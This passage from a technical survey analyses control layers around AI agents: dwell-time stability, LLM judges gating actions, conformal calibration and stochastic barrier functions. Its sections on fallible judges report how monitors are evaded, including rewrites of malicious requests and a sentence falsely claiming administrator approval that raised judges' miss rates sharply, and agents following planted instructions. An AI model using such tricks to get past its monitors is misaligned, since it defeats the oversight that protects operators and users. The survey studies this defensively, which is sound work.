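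In a control layer, the burst allowance is useful mainly for emergencies. The switch to the fallback should not have to wait for a timer, so the designer can reserve the allowance for that switch and hold the agent to the fixed wait.

A minimum wait between switches that engineers have established by some other method may be unsafe if the system meets it only on average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) examines this difference. Let mode A take (x, y) to (x/2, (x+y)/2) and mode B take (x, y) to (8y, 0). Two steps of B always give zero, so the system settles if every stay in a mode lasts at least two steps. But three steps of A followed by one of B also average two steps per stay, and they take (1, 0) to (3, 0), so repeating this pattern triples the state every four steps.

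### Adaptation and delay use up the same margin

Eslami and Yu study an agent that switches between modes and also adjusts parameters, revises goals and rearranges the controller's components. The agent's decisions also arrive late. Their analysis is in continuous time, so V shrinks at a rate of γ per second within a mode instead of by a factor a per step.

In their first theorem, the agent switches modes and also adapts the controller's parameters, at a speed of at most ρ. The constant $L_\theta$ measures how strongly V reacts to those changes. The plant converges to its target if γ is greater than $L_\theta\rho$ and the average dwell time satisfies

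$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln\nu}{\gamma - L_\theta\,\rho}$$

Without adaptation, this is the waiting rule in seconds. With adaptation, part of the decay offsets the changing parameters, so less remains to offset the switches, and an agent that adapts faster has to switch less often. An agent that always chooses the mode that looks best at the moment may destabilise the plant if this makes it switch too often.

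Delay reduces the margin in the same way. If the total delay is at most $\bar\tau$, it costs $\beta\bar\tau$, where β measures the plant's sensitivity to delay. The second theorem combines all the costs in one budget:

$$\frac{\ln\nu_c}{\tau_{a,c}} + \frac{\ln\nu_\sigma}{\tau_{a,\sigma}} + \beta\,\bar\tau + L_d\,\eta + L_\theta\,\rho < \gamma$$

Here η is the speed at which goals and other design variables change, and $L_d$ is the sensitivity of V to them. The first two terms account for rearranging components and switching controllers. Eslami and Yu point out that different agents may control different terms, in which case no single agent can check the sum. A shared control layer could check it, because it receives every proposed change.

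The second theorem needs a correction because two of its assumptions conflict. It requires V to be at least proportional to the squared size of the whole state, including the parameters and goals, and to decay at rate γ while the parameters and goals are frozen. But a nonzero frozen parameter keeps V above a fixed positive level, so V cannot keep decaying. The same proof works if V measures only the plant and the agent's memory, but it then shows only that the plant and memory settle.

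Eslami and Yu simulated a plant with two state variables, using γ = 0.609 and ν = 2.2. Their two runs with all the mechanisms active had these budgets:

| Term (per second) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Decay available | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Left over | +0.217 | −4.662 |
| Outcome | Converged | Diverged |

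These runs are consistent with the theorem but hardly test the budget as a sum, because in the second run the adaptation term alone was more than four times the available decay.

A sharper test varied the dwell time without adaptation or delay. The formula predicts stability above 1.30 seconds. The text reports an observed threshold of about 1.2 seconds, but a figure caption gives about 1.35. A sufficient condition can overestimate the dwell time needed for stability but cannot underestimate it, so if 1.35 seconds is right, the estimated constants are wrong.

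The simulated equation, as printed, contains a delayed-state term that remains when the delay is zero, but γ comes from a matrix without that term. Including it lowers the slower mode's decay rate to about 0.10 per second, and with the same ν the formula would then require almost 8 seconds. This is another reason to treat the close match as weak evidence for the formula's accuracy.

Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to bound for complex decision processes such as language models. A layer can remove part of this difficulty by limiting how fast parameters can change. The designer then chooses the speed ρ, and $L_\theta$ depends on V, not on the model. The layer can also discard answers that arrive too late. Engineers still need a valid γ, β and ν for the plant and its controllers.

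### Hysteresis

Hysteresis slows switching without a timer. In Eslami and Yu's version, the system switches to mode 1 when a score rises to h, switches to mode 2 when it falls to −h, and keeps the current mode in between, so the score must move at least 2h between switches. If the score can change by at most M per step, the system stays in each mode for at least 2h/M steps. With M = 0.1, a threshold of h = 0.35 guarantees the seven steps from the earlier example.

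The guarantee depends on M, the limit on how fast the score can change. A score calculated from a water level has such a limit because the level cannot jump. But a language model's confidence in a plan may go from 0.9 to −0.9 between two calls because a sentence in the prompt has changed, crossing the whole band at once. A timer in the layer enforces the wait between setting changes regardless of the model's output.

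Hespanha and Morse avoid sudden jumps by basing the decision on accumulated errors. Their supervisor has m candidate controllers, each based on a different model of the plant, and records how badly each model has predicted the plant's output, with old errors fading at a rate set by λ. It switches only if a rival's error, multiplied by 1 + h, is no greater than the current one's. With h = 0.5, the rival has to be better by a third. If one of the models is correct, the average dwell time is at least

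$$\frac{\ln(1+h)}{2\lambda m}$$

so doubling the number of candidates halves the guaranteed wait. Earlier proofs for hysteresis had relied on switching eventually stopping, which persistent noise usually prevents. This one shows that all signals stay bounded even if switching never stops, provided λ is small enough compared with ln(1 + h).

### When the target itself changes

The waiting rule assumes that all modes have the same target. At mode $p$'s target, $V_p$ is zero, so $V_q \le \nu V_p$ forces $V_q$ to be zero there too. An agent that chooses goals violates this assumption.

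Suppose the state moves a fifth of the way to its target at each step, and the agent switches the target between 0 and 10 every seven steps. The state ends up swinging between about 1.7 and 8.3. It stays bounded but never settles, however long the agent waits between changes.

Veer and Poulakakis (2018), in *Ultimate Boundedness for Switched Systems with Multiple Equilibria Under Disturbances*, prove a general version for discrete time. They assume that each mode is input-to-state stable and that, far from the targets, there is a bound on how much faster one mode's Lyapunov function can grow than another's. If switching is slow enough on average, the state eventually remains in a bounded region that contains all the targets. Larger disturbances make this region larger, but even without disturbances it does not shrink to a point. The state may also enter the smaller region that applies without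 disturbances and leave it again before settling there.

The motivating example is a walking robot that combines several gaits, each with its own equilibrium. Even if slow switching keeps the robot stable, the robot can still collide with something on the way from one target to another. The control layer therefore has to enforce the safe region separately, for instance with a barrier filter.

### Two agents that undo each other's changes

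Switching can also cause problems when two agents share the same settings. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, ran two agents on a working 5G network with a simulated radio link. One agent gave urgent traffic a larger quota whenever its messages arrived late. The other saved energy by cutting total capacity whenever some of it was unused. Neither agent had any information about the other, and both acted on old measurements. The energy agent treated the extra quota as waste and cut capacity, which made messages late again.

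The control layer accepts a change only if the quotas stay within fixed limits, the change is large enough to matter, and nobody has changed the same variable recently. The required wait is longer than the loop delay, which is the time a change takes to show up in the measurements. With a shorter wait, an agent may repeat its last change before it can see the effect, and overshoot.

The layer reduced the recurring swings from 8.4 to 0.4 resource blocks, out of 51 in the cell, and cut the other traffic's throughput loss from 40–55% to 0.3%. It did not make the urgent messages arrive on time more often. The agents followed simple fixed rules, which makes it easier to attribute the swings to their interaction, but language models were not tested.

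Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also sketch a proof that the changes eventually stop. It assumes that the layer rejects any change that harms a more important goal. However, the layer limits quotas and capacity, not message delay, so it can accept a capacity cut that makes urgent messages late. The waiting period prevents overreaction to old data but does not reconcile opposing goals, so under the stated conditions the agents could continue their dispute forever, at one change per waiting period.

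### A fast loop that is still learning

The waiting rule also fails if the fast controller has no proof of stability within each mode. In *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (Li, 2026), the fast component is a reinforcement learner that divides a simulated satellite's bandwidth among 19 beams. A slower program sets the weights in the learner's reward, such as the penalty for an outage. On traffic patterns absent from its training data, a small neural network in the slow role achieved 325 megabits per second, while a fine-tuned language model with four billion parameters achieved 45. Li attributes the language model's poor result to inconsistent weights, although it changed them only nine or ten times per run.

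In another test, Li limited weight changes to one per thousand steps, about five times the usual interval, and made them gradual. Throughput was 35 megabits per second, compared with 83 without the limit. This is likely because each change of reward makes the learner's estimates of future reward wrong, and it has to relearn them. Nobody had shown that a thousand steps were enough for relearning, so the value of *a* needed to calculate a wait was unknown.

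*Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) tests restrictions on changes in a simulation of loneliness in a population. A controller that moved each parameter by at most 0.05 and then waited seven simulated days did 11.7% better than a language model that set the parameters freely. The language model also did slightly worse than fixed parameters. But the controller calculated its changes with explicit formulas, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap.

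### Is a wrong answer just a disturbance?

In the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan treat the language model as a component of a networked control system, whose signals can arrive late or not at all. The model sends settings θ to the fast controller, which keeps them until the next successful call. Each fault of the model then corresponds to a familiar problem:

| Fault | Treated as |
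|---|---|
| Slow answer | Delay |
| Failed call | Lost packet |
| Number rounded to the available tokens | Limited measurement precision |
| Plausible but wrong answer | Bounded disturbance |

The comparison works well for failed calls because the old setting stays in force. If that setting is stable, a missed change only lengthens the time the loop spends in it. The old goal can still become unsafe, for example if a lane closes.

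The effect of a slow answer depends on which loop has to wait for it. With the constants in Eslami and Yu's simulation, a total delay of 0.24 seconds would use up the whole budget, and a language model may take several seconds. But their total includes both the time to choose a goal and the time to compute a command. If the fast controller keeps reacting to new measurements while the language model runs, the model's delay makes the goal outdated but doesn't slow the controller's reactions. That is different from a delay inside the fast loop, such as late braking on the cart.

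To account for wrong answers, Du and Chan write the model's output as the ideal setting plus an error, $\theta = \theta^* + \delta$. If the controller's command changes by at most L times the change in θ, the command is wrong by at most $L\|\delta\|$. An input-to-state stable loop then ends up near its target, at a distance that depends on the size of the error and the time between calls. Long waits under the waiting rule protect stability, but they can increase this distance because the settings become outdated.

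Whether the error really acts as a bounded disturbance depends on what the model sets. Take the controller

$$x[k+1] = x[k] - \theta\,(x[k] - r)$$

with the correct target r = 10 and the correct gain θ = 0.5.

- **Wrong target.** If the model answers 13, every command is off by 1.5, and the state converges to 13. The error is a bounded disturbance and the loop is stable, but if there is a wall at 12, the system crashes into it.
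- **Wrong gain.** If the model answers 2.5, the distance from the target is multiplied by −1.5 at each step, and the state diverges. The gain is wrong by only 2, but the command is wrong by twice the distance from the target, so its error has no fixed bound.
- **Wrong mode.** If the model chooses "dock at station B" instead of "dock at station A", there may be no meaningful sense in which the error is small.

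Du and Chan include targets, gains and modes among the settings a model may choose. They call their stability statement "a design template, not a theorem" and concede that a language model's error is neither small nor well characterised. They also find little analysis in the literature of stability across mode changes triggered by language models.

A layer that accepts only settings engineers have verified in advance does not need a bound on the model's error. It would reject a gain of 2.5, for example. If the verified modes share a target and the layer enforces the required wait between changes, the plant is stable for every sequence of settings the agent chooses. Wrong goals are harder to prevent, because station A and station B may both belong on the list. The layer can then keep the robot stable and clear of obstacles while it travels to the wrong station.

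## What can still be guaranteed when the check can err or the outcome is random?

The guarantees so far allow no exceptions as long as their assumptions hold, but some layers cannot offer that. A model that checks emails for personal data is sometimes wrong, and a robot on a slippery floor may slide further than any bound its designers chose. The guarantee then holds only with some probability, which falls the longer the system runs.

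### How small risks add up

Suppose a layer has a chance p of letting a violation through at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one violation in N steps is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With p = 0.1% and N = 1,000, this is 63%. To keep the total near 1%, p has to be about 0.001%.

If the errors are correlated, this formula doesn't apply. With the same 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps can be anything from 0.1%, when one run in a thousand has a violation at every step and the others have none, to 100%, when every run has exactly one. A designer who knows nothing about the correlation can still use the union bound, which limits that chance to Np. Keeping it to 1% over 1,000 steps again requires 0.001% per step.

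Correlated errors also limit how much a second judge helps. Two judges that each miss 10% of violations miss 1% together if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Ray tried twelve rewrites on 34 malicious requests that a judge had previously flagged. The rewrites raised the miss rate of a 32-billion-parameter judge by 45 percentage points. Adding a 70-billion-parameter judge, and blocking a request if either judge flagged it, reduced the increase only to 41 points. The sample is small and selected, but the result is a reason not to multiply miss rates.

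The risk per step also depends on the agent. If the judge misses 10% of violations and the agent proposes a violation in 1% of steps, the risk is 0.1% per step. But an agent that follows a planted instruction may propose a violation at every step, and the chance that at least one of 20 violations gets through is 88%. A guarantee that relies on the agent's usual behaviour therefore does not hold for every agent.

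### False blocks against misses

For a single decision, Ray works out the best that a gate can do with a fallible judge. The miss rate is the share of violations that the gate allows, and the false-block rate is the share of compliant actions that it blocks. Take an invented judge that gives one of three scores:

| Score | Share of violations | Share of compliant actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
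| High | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| Medium | 18% | 25% | 0.72 |
| Low | 2% | 70% | 0.03 |

Suppose a gate scores each action's risk as low, medium or high. If it blocks only high scores, it misses 20% of violations and blocks 5% of compliant actions. If it also blocks medium scores, it misses 2% and blocks 30%. Catching that last 2%, which get low scores, would require blocking every action. If the gate blocks high scores and a random half of medium scores, it misses 11% and blocks 17.5%. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no other rule based on these scores can miss fewer violations without blocking more compliant actions. The best rule starts by blocking the scores that are most common among violations relative to compliant actions, and randomises at the cutoff.

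More information can improve the trade-off, but further processing of the same scores cannot. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls. The instruction came from the user for one call in each pair and from untrusted tool output for the other, so a judge that read only the call could do no better than chance. When the judges could also read the instruction's source, one with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call a higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest.

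### A certificate from examples

To use such a judge, an operator has to choose a threshold for blocking. Conformal calibration chooses it from examples and limits the risk without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. The operator collects n violations, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a total risk of at most δ over H steps, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

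$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{(n+1)\,\delta}{H} \right\rfloor$$

The gate blocks every action that scores at or above the threshold. A new violation is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it scores below the threshold with probability at most k/(n+1), which is at most δ/H. By the union bound, the probability that the gate misses a violation at any of the H steps is at most δ.

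"Equally likely" is an assumption, called exchangeability, that the violations in the sample and those in operation are like draws from one shuffled pack. A new type of attack or a different group of users can make it false. The bound is also an average over all the samples the operator might have collected, so an unlucky sample can produce a gate with a risk higher than δ.

If k is zero, the gate blocks everything, and the certificate still holds because no violation gets through. With 99 examples of violations and a 10% target, k is 10 for a single decision, but for a 20-step episode the formula gives 0.5, which rounds down to zero. For a 1% target over 1,000 steps, the gate needs at least 99,999 such examples before it can let anything through.

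Calibrating on whole episodes removes the factor H, so 99 recorded episodes can be enough for a 1% target. But the recorded episodes have to be exchangeable with those in operation, which means they must reflect any effect the gate has on the agent.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 requests from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Of these, 97 were legitimate tasks and 35 were attackers' goals, and the judges read them without any context. Each calibration used half the data, so at a 5% target there were too few attacks and all 23 gates blocked everything. Across four targets, the 92 combinations of judge and target came out as follows:

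| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Blocked everything | 24 |
| Miss rate within the target, even at its upper confidence limit | 26 |
| Measured miss rate within the target, but upper limit above it | 42 |

Meeting a target could mean blocking many legitimate tasks. At a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate tasks. The share blocked depends heavily on the judge and the task. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, also at a 10% target, a judge with 0.5 billion parameters blocked every compliant call, one with 3 billion blocked 58%, and one with 7 billion blocked 3%.

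### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Two agents that behave identically without a gate can behave differently with one. In Ray's example, both agents sometimes propose a violation at the first step, and if it goes ahead, neither proposes another. If the gate blocks that violation, one agent behaves well afterwards, but the other may propose a new one. Logs recorded without the gate are the same for both agents, so an operator cannot work out from them how much blocking each agent will need.

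When agents retry, it helps if the gate takes into account what it has already blocked. Ray calculated how many compliant actions three gates would block per episode, on average, at a 5% risk in a two-step model. A gate that used the full history blocked 0.55, one that used only the current score and step number blocked 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocked 1.14. Ray's gate for exact rules ignores blocked attempts, but when the judge can err, those attempts are evidence about the next proposal.

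Ray also ran a 7-billion-parameter agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with planted instructions, once without a gate and once with each of two gates:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The reduction from 45 to 30 was not statistically significant. The stricter gate clearly worked, but mostly by blocking a lot. In the office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. Gemma-2-9B had been the reference judge in the static test, but at three thresholds it did not significantly reduce attacks on the running agent.

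In a paired rerun of 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Outcomes also varied between runs without a gate, where the same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 the second. This variation weakens the evidence for Ray's conclusion that blocking diverted the agent into the attacks that succeeded only with a gate. Comparing two ungated runs episode by episode would show how many of the 22 are ordinary variation. The argument about the two agents does not depend on this experiment.

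### When attackers write for the judge

An attacker can also alter the text that the judge reads without changing the action itself. Let η be the most that permitted alterations can raise the miss rate at any threshold. Ray proves that the risk of an unsafe episode is then at most

$$\delta + H\eta$$

If engineers have established a value of η below δ/H, they can restore the original guarantee by calibrating to δ/H − η per step. For a 10% target over 20 steps, η has to be below half a percentage point.

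The judges in Ray's test were far from that. Adding a 16-token sentence claiming that an administrator had approved the request raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Gemma-2-9B went from missing 23% of attacks to missing 80%. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive. Tests like this can only give a lower bound on η, since a different sentence might work better. Nobody has a method for proving an upper bound on η for arbitrary rewording. The daily payment cap is not affected by this attack because it does not use a judge.

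### Barrier functions under random disturbances

A physical layer may check every action correctly and still face a random outcome. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, prove a bound for this case in discrete time. Their function B, unlike the margin h, is high in unsafe states. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
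- B(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
- The expected value of B rises by at most c per step: $\mathbb{E}[B(x[k+1]) \mid x[k]] \le B(x[k]) + c$.

The chance of entering an unsafe state within N steps is then at most

$$B(x[0]) + cN$$

With B(x[0]) = 0.001, c = 0.00001 and N = 1,000, the bound is 0.001 + 0.01, or 1.1%.

The proof tracks $M[k] = B(x[k]) + c(N-k)$. At each step the second term falls by c and B rises by at most c on average, so the expected value of M never rises. If each run is stopped at its first unsafe state, or at step N if it reaches none, the expected value of M at the stopping point is at most its starting value, B(x[0]) + cN. M is never negative and is at least 1 in every run that stops in an unsafe state, so the probability of stopping in an unsafe state is also at most B(x[0]) + cN. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) gives essentially this argument for discrete-time barrier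 functions. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, trace the method back to work by Kushner in 1967.

A control layer can enforce the third condition by allowing only actions that satisfy it. The bound then holds for every sequence of proposals, provided the agent cannot predict the noise. Jagtap and colleagues also assume that the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise. A gust of wind that lasts many steps breaks this assumption unless the model includes the wind in the state.

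Suppose a robot has to stay within 10 metres of a line, and its distance x from the line follows

$$x[k+1] = 0.8\,x[k] + w[k]$$

where w has mean zero and variance 0.001 m². Take B(x) = x²/100. Its expected next value is 0.64B + 0.00001, so c = 0.00001 works, and a robot that starts 0.32 metres from the line has B = 0.001. These are the numbers that gave 1.1%.

If w is normally distributed, its typical size is 3 centimetres, and a 10-metre excursion is practically impossible. The bound is much higher because it covers every kind of noise with this variance. For example, the noise could be zero at almost every step but throw the robot 10 metres to one side or the other about once in 100,000 steps. A robot that starts on the line would then have a 0.995% chance of an unsafe excursion within 1,000 steps, close to the 1% bound for that start. Most barrier methods give only an upper bound on the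 risk. Xue and colleagues add conditions that also give a lower bound, so engineers can tell how much the upper bound might overstate the risk.

The bound also grows with time. In the example with B(x[0]) = 0.001, it reaches 100% after 99,900 steps. With c = 0 it would stay constant forever, but Jagtap and colleagues note that this generally requires noise that dies out at the target. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) notes that if the noise can be arbitrarily large, the system eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1. Claims of certain safety under random noise therefore deserve suspicion. A 2021 paper on continuous-time barrier functions contained such a theorem. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed with a toy example that the theorem was false, and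 derived a modified condition that does guarantee safety with probability 1.

Mestres and colleagues limit the risk at each step instead of the average rise. Their filter allows an action only if the ordinary barrier condition will hold with probability at least 1 − δ, so a run of N steps stays safe with probability at least $(1-\delta)^N$. In their simulations of a robot in a narrow corridor, δ was 10% and a run had 20 steps. This guarantees only a 12% chance of a safe run, but far more than 12% of the runs were safe. They also tested a real four-legged robot on a slippery ramp. With a filter based on 5,000 recorded steps, it stayed in the corridor in four of five runs. It consistently left the corridor with no filter or with one that ignored disturbances.

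An external camera system measured that robot's position. According to *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026), earlier discrete-time results for random disturbances largely assume that the controller has access to the full state, which many robots outside a laboratory must estimate.

### What a probabilistic shield's threshold means

The shields described earlier block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. When every action carries some risk, they would block every action. Probabilistic shields instead use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

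*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a common form of probabilistic shield. For each action, the shield computes the chance of a violation within the next h steps if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It allows the action if that chance is at most θ. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest one and any that are nearly as safe.

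θ is not the risk of the whole run. Suppose θ is 1% and a delivery robot can take shortcuts that each carry a 1% risk of a crash. The shield allows the first shortcut, because the robot could drive safely afterwards. It allows the second for the same reason, since it keeps no record of risks already taken. A robot that takes 100 shortcuts crashes with probability 63%.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) measures each action's risk relative to that of the safest available action. The shield therefore always allows at least one action, even if the safest one has a 30% risk. Looking further ahead makes the agent less likely to reach a state where even the safest action is risky, but takes more computation. In most of the paper's experiments with the game Snake, agents trained with a shield learned less safe policies than agents trained without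 one, so the shield had to stay on after training.

To limit the risk of a whole run, a shield has to track how much risk the agent may still take. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the agent a violation budget, for instance 1%. Before each action, the agent assigns a remaining budget to every state that might follow, with a violation counting as 100%. The shield allows the action only if the expected remaining budget is no more than the current one. If a robot took a shortcut with a 1% risk of violation, it would use up the whole budget and could take no further risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the budget and, under mild assumptions, that the shield permits every policy that keeps it there.

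All these calculations need transition probabilities, which developers often have to estimate. Brorholt and colleagues describe an action whose risk lies somewhere between 10% and 30%, when the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it. Allowing the action lets the agent collect data that will narrow the range, but the true risk may be above the limit.

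### Risk under the model and confidence in the model

A 1% risk from a barrier function or a shield is a probability over the modelled noise, so each run has at most a 1% chance of failing if the noise matches the model. When engineers estimate the noise from data, there is a second probability, the chance that unrepresentative data made the estimate wrong.

For the robot with rare 10-metre jolts, a recording of 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of containing no jolt, and an engineer who relied on it would conclude that there is no noise. To be 95% confident that jolts occur less than once in 100,000 steps, the engineer needs about 300,000 steps without a jolt.

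Mestres and colleagues keep the two probabilities separate. One of their methods picks an action that would have been safe under every recorded disturbance. With a single adjustable input, and under a convexity condition, it needs at most about

$$\frac{2}{\delta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1\right)$$

recordings for a risk of δ at one step with confidence 1 − β. Both δ and β add up over a run. For a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps with 99% confidence, each has to be about 0.00001, and the formula gives 2.5 million recordings. In the corridor simulation β was 1% per step, so the formal result for 20 steps was 80% confidence in at least a 12% chance of safety.

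Their proof has a gap where it extends the guarantee from one decision to a whole run. The confidence statement holds for each fixed state, but the states the robot reaches depend on its earlier actions, which depended on the same data. The data could be misleading for exactly the states those actions lead to. A confidence statement that covers all states at once closes the gap. The corridor simulation allows such a statement because the sideways push has the same distribution wherever the robot is.

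Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also state both the risk budget and the confidence level. Their shield keeps the risk within the budget for all transition probabilities in a learned range, and the range contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. In their experiments, shields built on single best estimates of these probabilities sometimes exceeded the permitted risk. With 95% confidence and a 1% budget, the chance of a violation in one run can still be almost 6%, because misleading data can produce a range that misses the true probabilities.

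The two probabilities also have different effects across many machines. If a thousand robots each have a 1% risk of failure from independent noise, about ten of them fail, but if they all rely on the same incorrect noise model, the stated risk is wrong for all thousand.

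## What do two 2026 proofs about language-model agents establish?

Two papers from 2026 prove guarantees for control layers around language-model agents. One layer supervises software agents and robots, and the other restricts an agent that configures a company's cyber-defences. Both papers use terms from control theory, such as "stability", which can refer to a robot arm or only to the software that supervises it. The value of each theorem depends on which quantity it covers and who must ensure that its assumptions hold.

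### Five gears for one agent

*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) describes a discrete-time layer for agents that work without continuous human oversight. The layer addresses three failures: unchecked actions, unstable behaviour in an unconstrained loop, and unhandled errors that stop the work.

The layer has five "execution gears" (obs, sug, plan, exec and int), which act as permissions for individual actions. The first four labels seem to stand for observing, suggesting, planning and executing, and the paper's abstract does not explain the fifth. The layer also has "utility-gated dispatch", which apparently lets an action go ahead only if its utility score passes a test, and "event-driven fallback", which switches to a fallback when certain events occur. For groups of agents, a slower mechanism above the gears assigns one of four governance states (Stable, Meta, Assisted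 and Regulated), which determine how much autonomy the system has.

Ramaswamy and Wang state five results for a single agent. They call the first four monotonic stability, execution safety, eventual stabilization and fallback completeness, and the fifth is an equivalence between the system and a gear-constrained Markov decision process. The abstract lists all five without definitions, assumptions or proofs, so readers can't verify them from the abstract alone. The usual meanings of the names show what to look for in the full proofs.

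Monotonic stability usually means that the system never gets worse by some measure. If faults can occur at any step, that measure cannot be an arm's position error, because a fault that knocks the arm 2 mm off its path raises the error immediately, whatever the layer does. A measure of the layer's own state, such as the number of permissions in use, could keep falling despite such faults, but the theorem would then be about the software and not the arm.

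Execution safety is probably the guarantee that no action runs without passing the layer's checks. If the check is a utility score, whether it prevents harm depends on how engineers calculate the score. For example, moving a robot arm straight across a work cell saves time even if another arm is in the way. A score based on measured positions can subtract the risk of collision, but if a language model estimates the score, the layer may approve a dangerous movement that the model has misjudged.

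The earlier counting proof about permission levels shows that a proof of eventual stabilization must limit upward shifts between gears, limit faults, or define stabilization differently.

Fallback completeness suggests that every error leads to some fallback. Engineers can prove this by checking each error on a list, but the proof covers only those errors. It also doesn't show that each fallback is safe. For example, a robot arm that stops while holding a part may block another arm's path.

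The equivalence result means that the layer and agent together behave like a Markov decision process in which the gear determines the available actions. This would let engineers use existing methods, for example to compute a shield for each gear. It does not guarantee safety, since such a process can still have terrible outcomes. The equivalence also requires the state to include everything that affects what happens next. If an arm becomes less accurate as it warms up and the state records only joint positions, the same recorded state can lead to different risks, and the equivalence fails.

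### Zero collisions under stated assumptions

For several robots, Ramaswamy and Wang combine consensus gating, separate gear permissions for each agent, control of how the robots meet, and a Lyapunov analysis of the whole group. They report distributed guarantees of safety and stability, "including zero collision under the stated assumptions". The abstract does not list those assumptions, but simple geometry is enough to work out some that any such proof needs.

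Suppose the layer tells two arms to stop when the measured gap between them shrinks to d. Each measured position may be wrong by up to e, and each arm may travel up to s before it stops. The arms are certain not to touch only if

$$d > 2(e+s)$$

With an error of 1 mm and a stopping distance of 5 cm, the gap has to be more than 10.2 cm. If the stop command can also arrive 0.1 seconds late while the arms move at 0.5 m/s, each arm covers another 5 cm, and the gap has to be more than 20.2 cm. Every input to this calculation is a claim about the machines that the theorem does not prove.

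Consensus does not remove these assumptions. Three agents that read the same badly calibrated camera can agree on the wrong position. If a broken connection prevents them from agreeing, the proof also needs a safe default for the layer to fall back on.

### The robot test

Ramaswamy and Wang evaluated the system on an assembly cell with three UR5 robot arms, using 10,000 Monte Carlo episodes (simulated runs with randomly drawn faults). The system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, and detected them 3.5 times faster.

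The fault sizes come from *Degradation Measurement of Robot Arm Position Accuracy*, a dataset from the US standards agency NIST. The agency programmed a UR5 robot arm to stop at randomly selected places under different temperatures, payloads and speeds. According to NIST, the dataset records the difference between the measured position of the arm's tool and the position calculated from the robot's nominal geometry. This makes the simulated position errors realistic in size. But the arm followed a programmed path, so the data don't measure how often three arms lose contact with one another or how often a language model proposes a bad movement.

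The detection rate is hard to interpret because the abstract does not give a false-alarm rate. A detector that raises an alarm at every step would detect every anomaly. In the speed comparison, the baseline's average may cover only the anomalies it detected, which are 2.1% of the total and perhaps the easiest to detect. The speed ratio also doesn't show whether detection is fast enough. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 35 cm in 0.7 seconds and 10 cm in 0.2 seconds, so even the shorter delay is too long if the gap is 8 cm.

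A correct theorem already covers every run that satisfies its assumptions, so 10,000 successful runs of that kind add nothing to it. But a single failure would reveal a mistake in the proof, the code or the simulator. Deliberately breaking an assumption in some runs also shows how badly the system fails without it. A simulation can't establish that a real cell satisfies the assumptions the programmer built into the simulator.

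The abstract does not give the number of collisions. If there were none in 10,000 independent episodes, we could be 95% confident that the collision rate in the simulation is below 0.03%. A cell that runs 1,000 such episodes a day could still have a collision about every three days. A proof would therefore be valuable here, provided its assumptions hold.

The layer missed 0.4% of anomalies in the test. This violates an assumption of the collision theorem if the theorem requires the layer to notice every anomaly. The theorem may instead require it to notice only large faults, or none at all, in which case the missed anomalies may not matter. The definitions in the proof would show which requirement applies.

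Theorems with these names need premises such as the following, whatever the exact definitions.

| Premise | Who must make it true | Did the reported test examine it? | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every movement passes through the layer | Engineers who assemble the cell | No result reported | An arm can move without permission |
| The utility score reflects danger | Designers of the score | No result reported | The layer can approve a harmful movement |
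| The layer notices every fault that needs a fallback | Designers of the sensors and detector | Yes, in simulation, where it missed 0.4% of anomalies | The agent stays in control during a fault |
| Position errors stay within a bound | Maker and maintainers of the arms | Partly, since the fault sizes come from measurements | Arms can touch although the calculated gap is safe |
| Arms stop, and messages arrive, in time | Engineers of the brakes and network | Detection time only | The safety gap is too small |
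| Upward shifts or faults eventually end | Designers or operators | No, since finite episodes can't show it | The gear may never settle |

### An agent that chooses from a catalogue

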